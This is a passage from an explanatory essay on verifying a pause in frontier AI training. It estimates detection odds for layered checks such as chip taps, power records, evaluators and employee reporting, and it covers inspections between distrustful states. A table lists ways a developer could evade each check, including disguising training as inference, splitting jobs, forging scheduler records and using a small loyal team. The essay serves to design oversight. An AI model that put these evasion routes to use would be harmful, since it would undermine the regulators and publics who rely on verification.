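Suppose each layer would miss a particular violation 30% of the time. If all six were independent, they would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time (0.3⁶). If the taps and sensors always failed together, and so did the three layers that depend on people, there would effectively be only three checks, and all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the violation took place on undeclared chips, devices attached to declared ones would not detect it. Unless governments also tracked chip sales, only the layers that depend on people would be left, and since these fail together, the chance of a miss would be 30%.

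The layers that depend on people need little preparation. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, and their summary gives no dates for this. Practical work was still small in scale in mid-2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot of taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, while a large data center has thousands of racks. Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both its failures and its successes.

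### A package for six weeks

In this example, a developer with a million H100-equivalents accepts the specimen clause for March and April 2027. The package below uses only methods available now.

| Check | Breach it would catch | How the developer could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and list of partners, lodged in January | Delaying a run that nobody had scheduled, or using an unlisted partner | By inventing the plan early, or hiding the partner well |
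| Rental contracts, and 430 serial numbers drawn from sellers' records | Using 6,900 or more undeclared chips | By buying through an unknown intermediary |
| Power and network records from every cloud provider | A large pretraining run | By disguising the run as inference |
| Seals and meters on new chips | Switching them on early | By replacing a seal or bypassing a meter |
| Evaluators with access to the ledger, job scheduler and messages | A mislabeled job on more than 1,000 chips | By splitting it into many small jobs |
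| Fingerprints of the models that serve customers | Putting a retrained model into service | By keeping the new model off those servers |
| Signed statements, interviews and a protected reporting channel | A breach that many employees know about | By using a small, loyal team |
| A random number that sets the data order of the next large run | Starting that run before the pause ends | By training a different model in secret |

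Reinforcement learning is a good test of the package of checks because it looks much like ordinary service to customers. Suppose the developer secretly trains an existing model on 20,000 chips, using about 2% of its computing time, and records the work as customer inference. Assume for illustration that the evaluators have a 60% chance of recognizing the job, that the providers' records have a 20% chance of exposing it, and that 40 employees know about it, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one employee report is then 33%.

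| Checks in use | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, provider records and employees | 79% |
| Without provider records | 73% |
| Without employees | 68% |
| Without evaluators | 46% |

These figures assume that the checks fail independently. Removing the evaluators weakens verification the most, so if a developer can make only one demanding disclosure, it should give them access to its scheduler and restricted clusters. The evaluators would be less likely to detect training if the developer forged both the scheduler's entries and the ledger.

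Together, the checks would probably miss a very small breach. Two engineers could copy the frozen model and fine-tune it for eight hours on 100 chips to see which new data improves it. That would break the promise not to change a Large Model's weights, but it would use less than a millionth of the available GPU-hours. The job would be too small for the evaluators' review, the copy would never reach a customer, and the chance that either engineer would report it is about 2%. The engineers could then delete the copy and use what they had learned in the next large run.

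The package also has to be in place before the pause begins. Amodei's essay appeared on the last day of November, the month in which pretraining was originally due to start. Inspectors who arrived the next day could have checked for training in December, but they would have had to rely on old records to check November.

### A long pause between distrustful states

A government breaking an international agreement could order its cloud companies, utilities and AI developers to support the same lie. It could also punish employees who spoke to foreign inspectors. Most of the checks in the six-week package would then lose much of their value, because they rely on people the government controls.

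The other side would need evidence it could collect or test for itself. It could count new chips at the factory, install taps that both sides had examined, and repeat sampled work on computers that both sides guard. Its intelligence services would search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, as in nuclear inspections. They also want any enforcement action to require approval from several parties, because a device that can shut down chips gives great power to whoever controls it.

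States that wanted such a pause before the hardware was ready could first switch off any cluster they could not verify, then turn it back on once its taps and sensors had survived serious attempts to defeat them. This would be very expensive, but inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off.

Permitted research also matters more in a long pause. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", a store of better training methods that builds up while developers can't use them in large runs. Another country could steal these methods during the pause, and progress could jump when training resumes.
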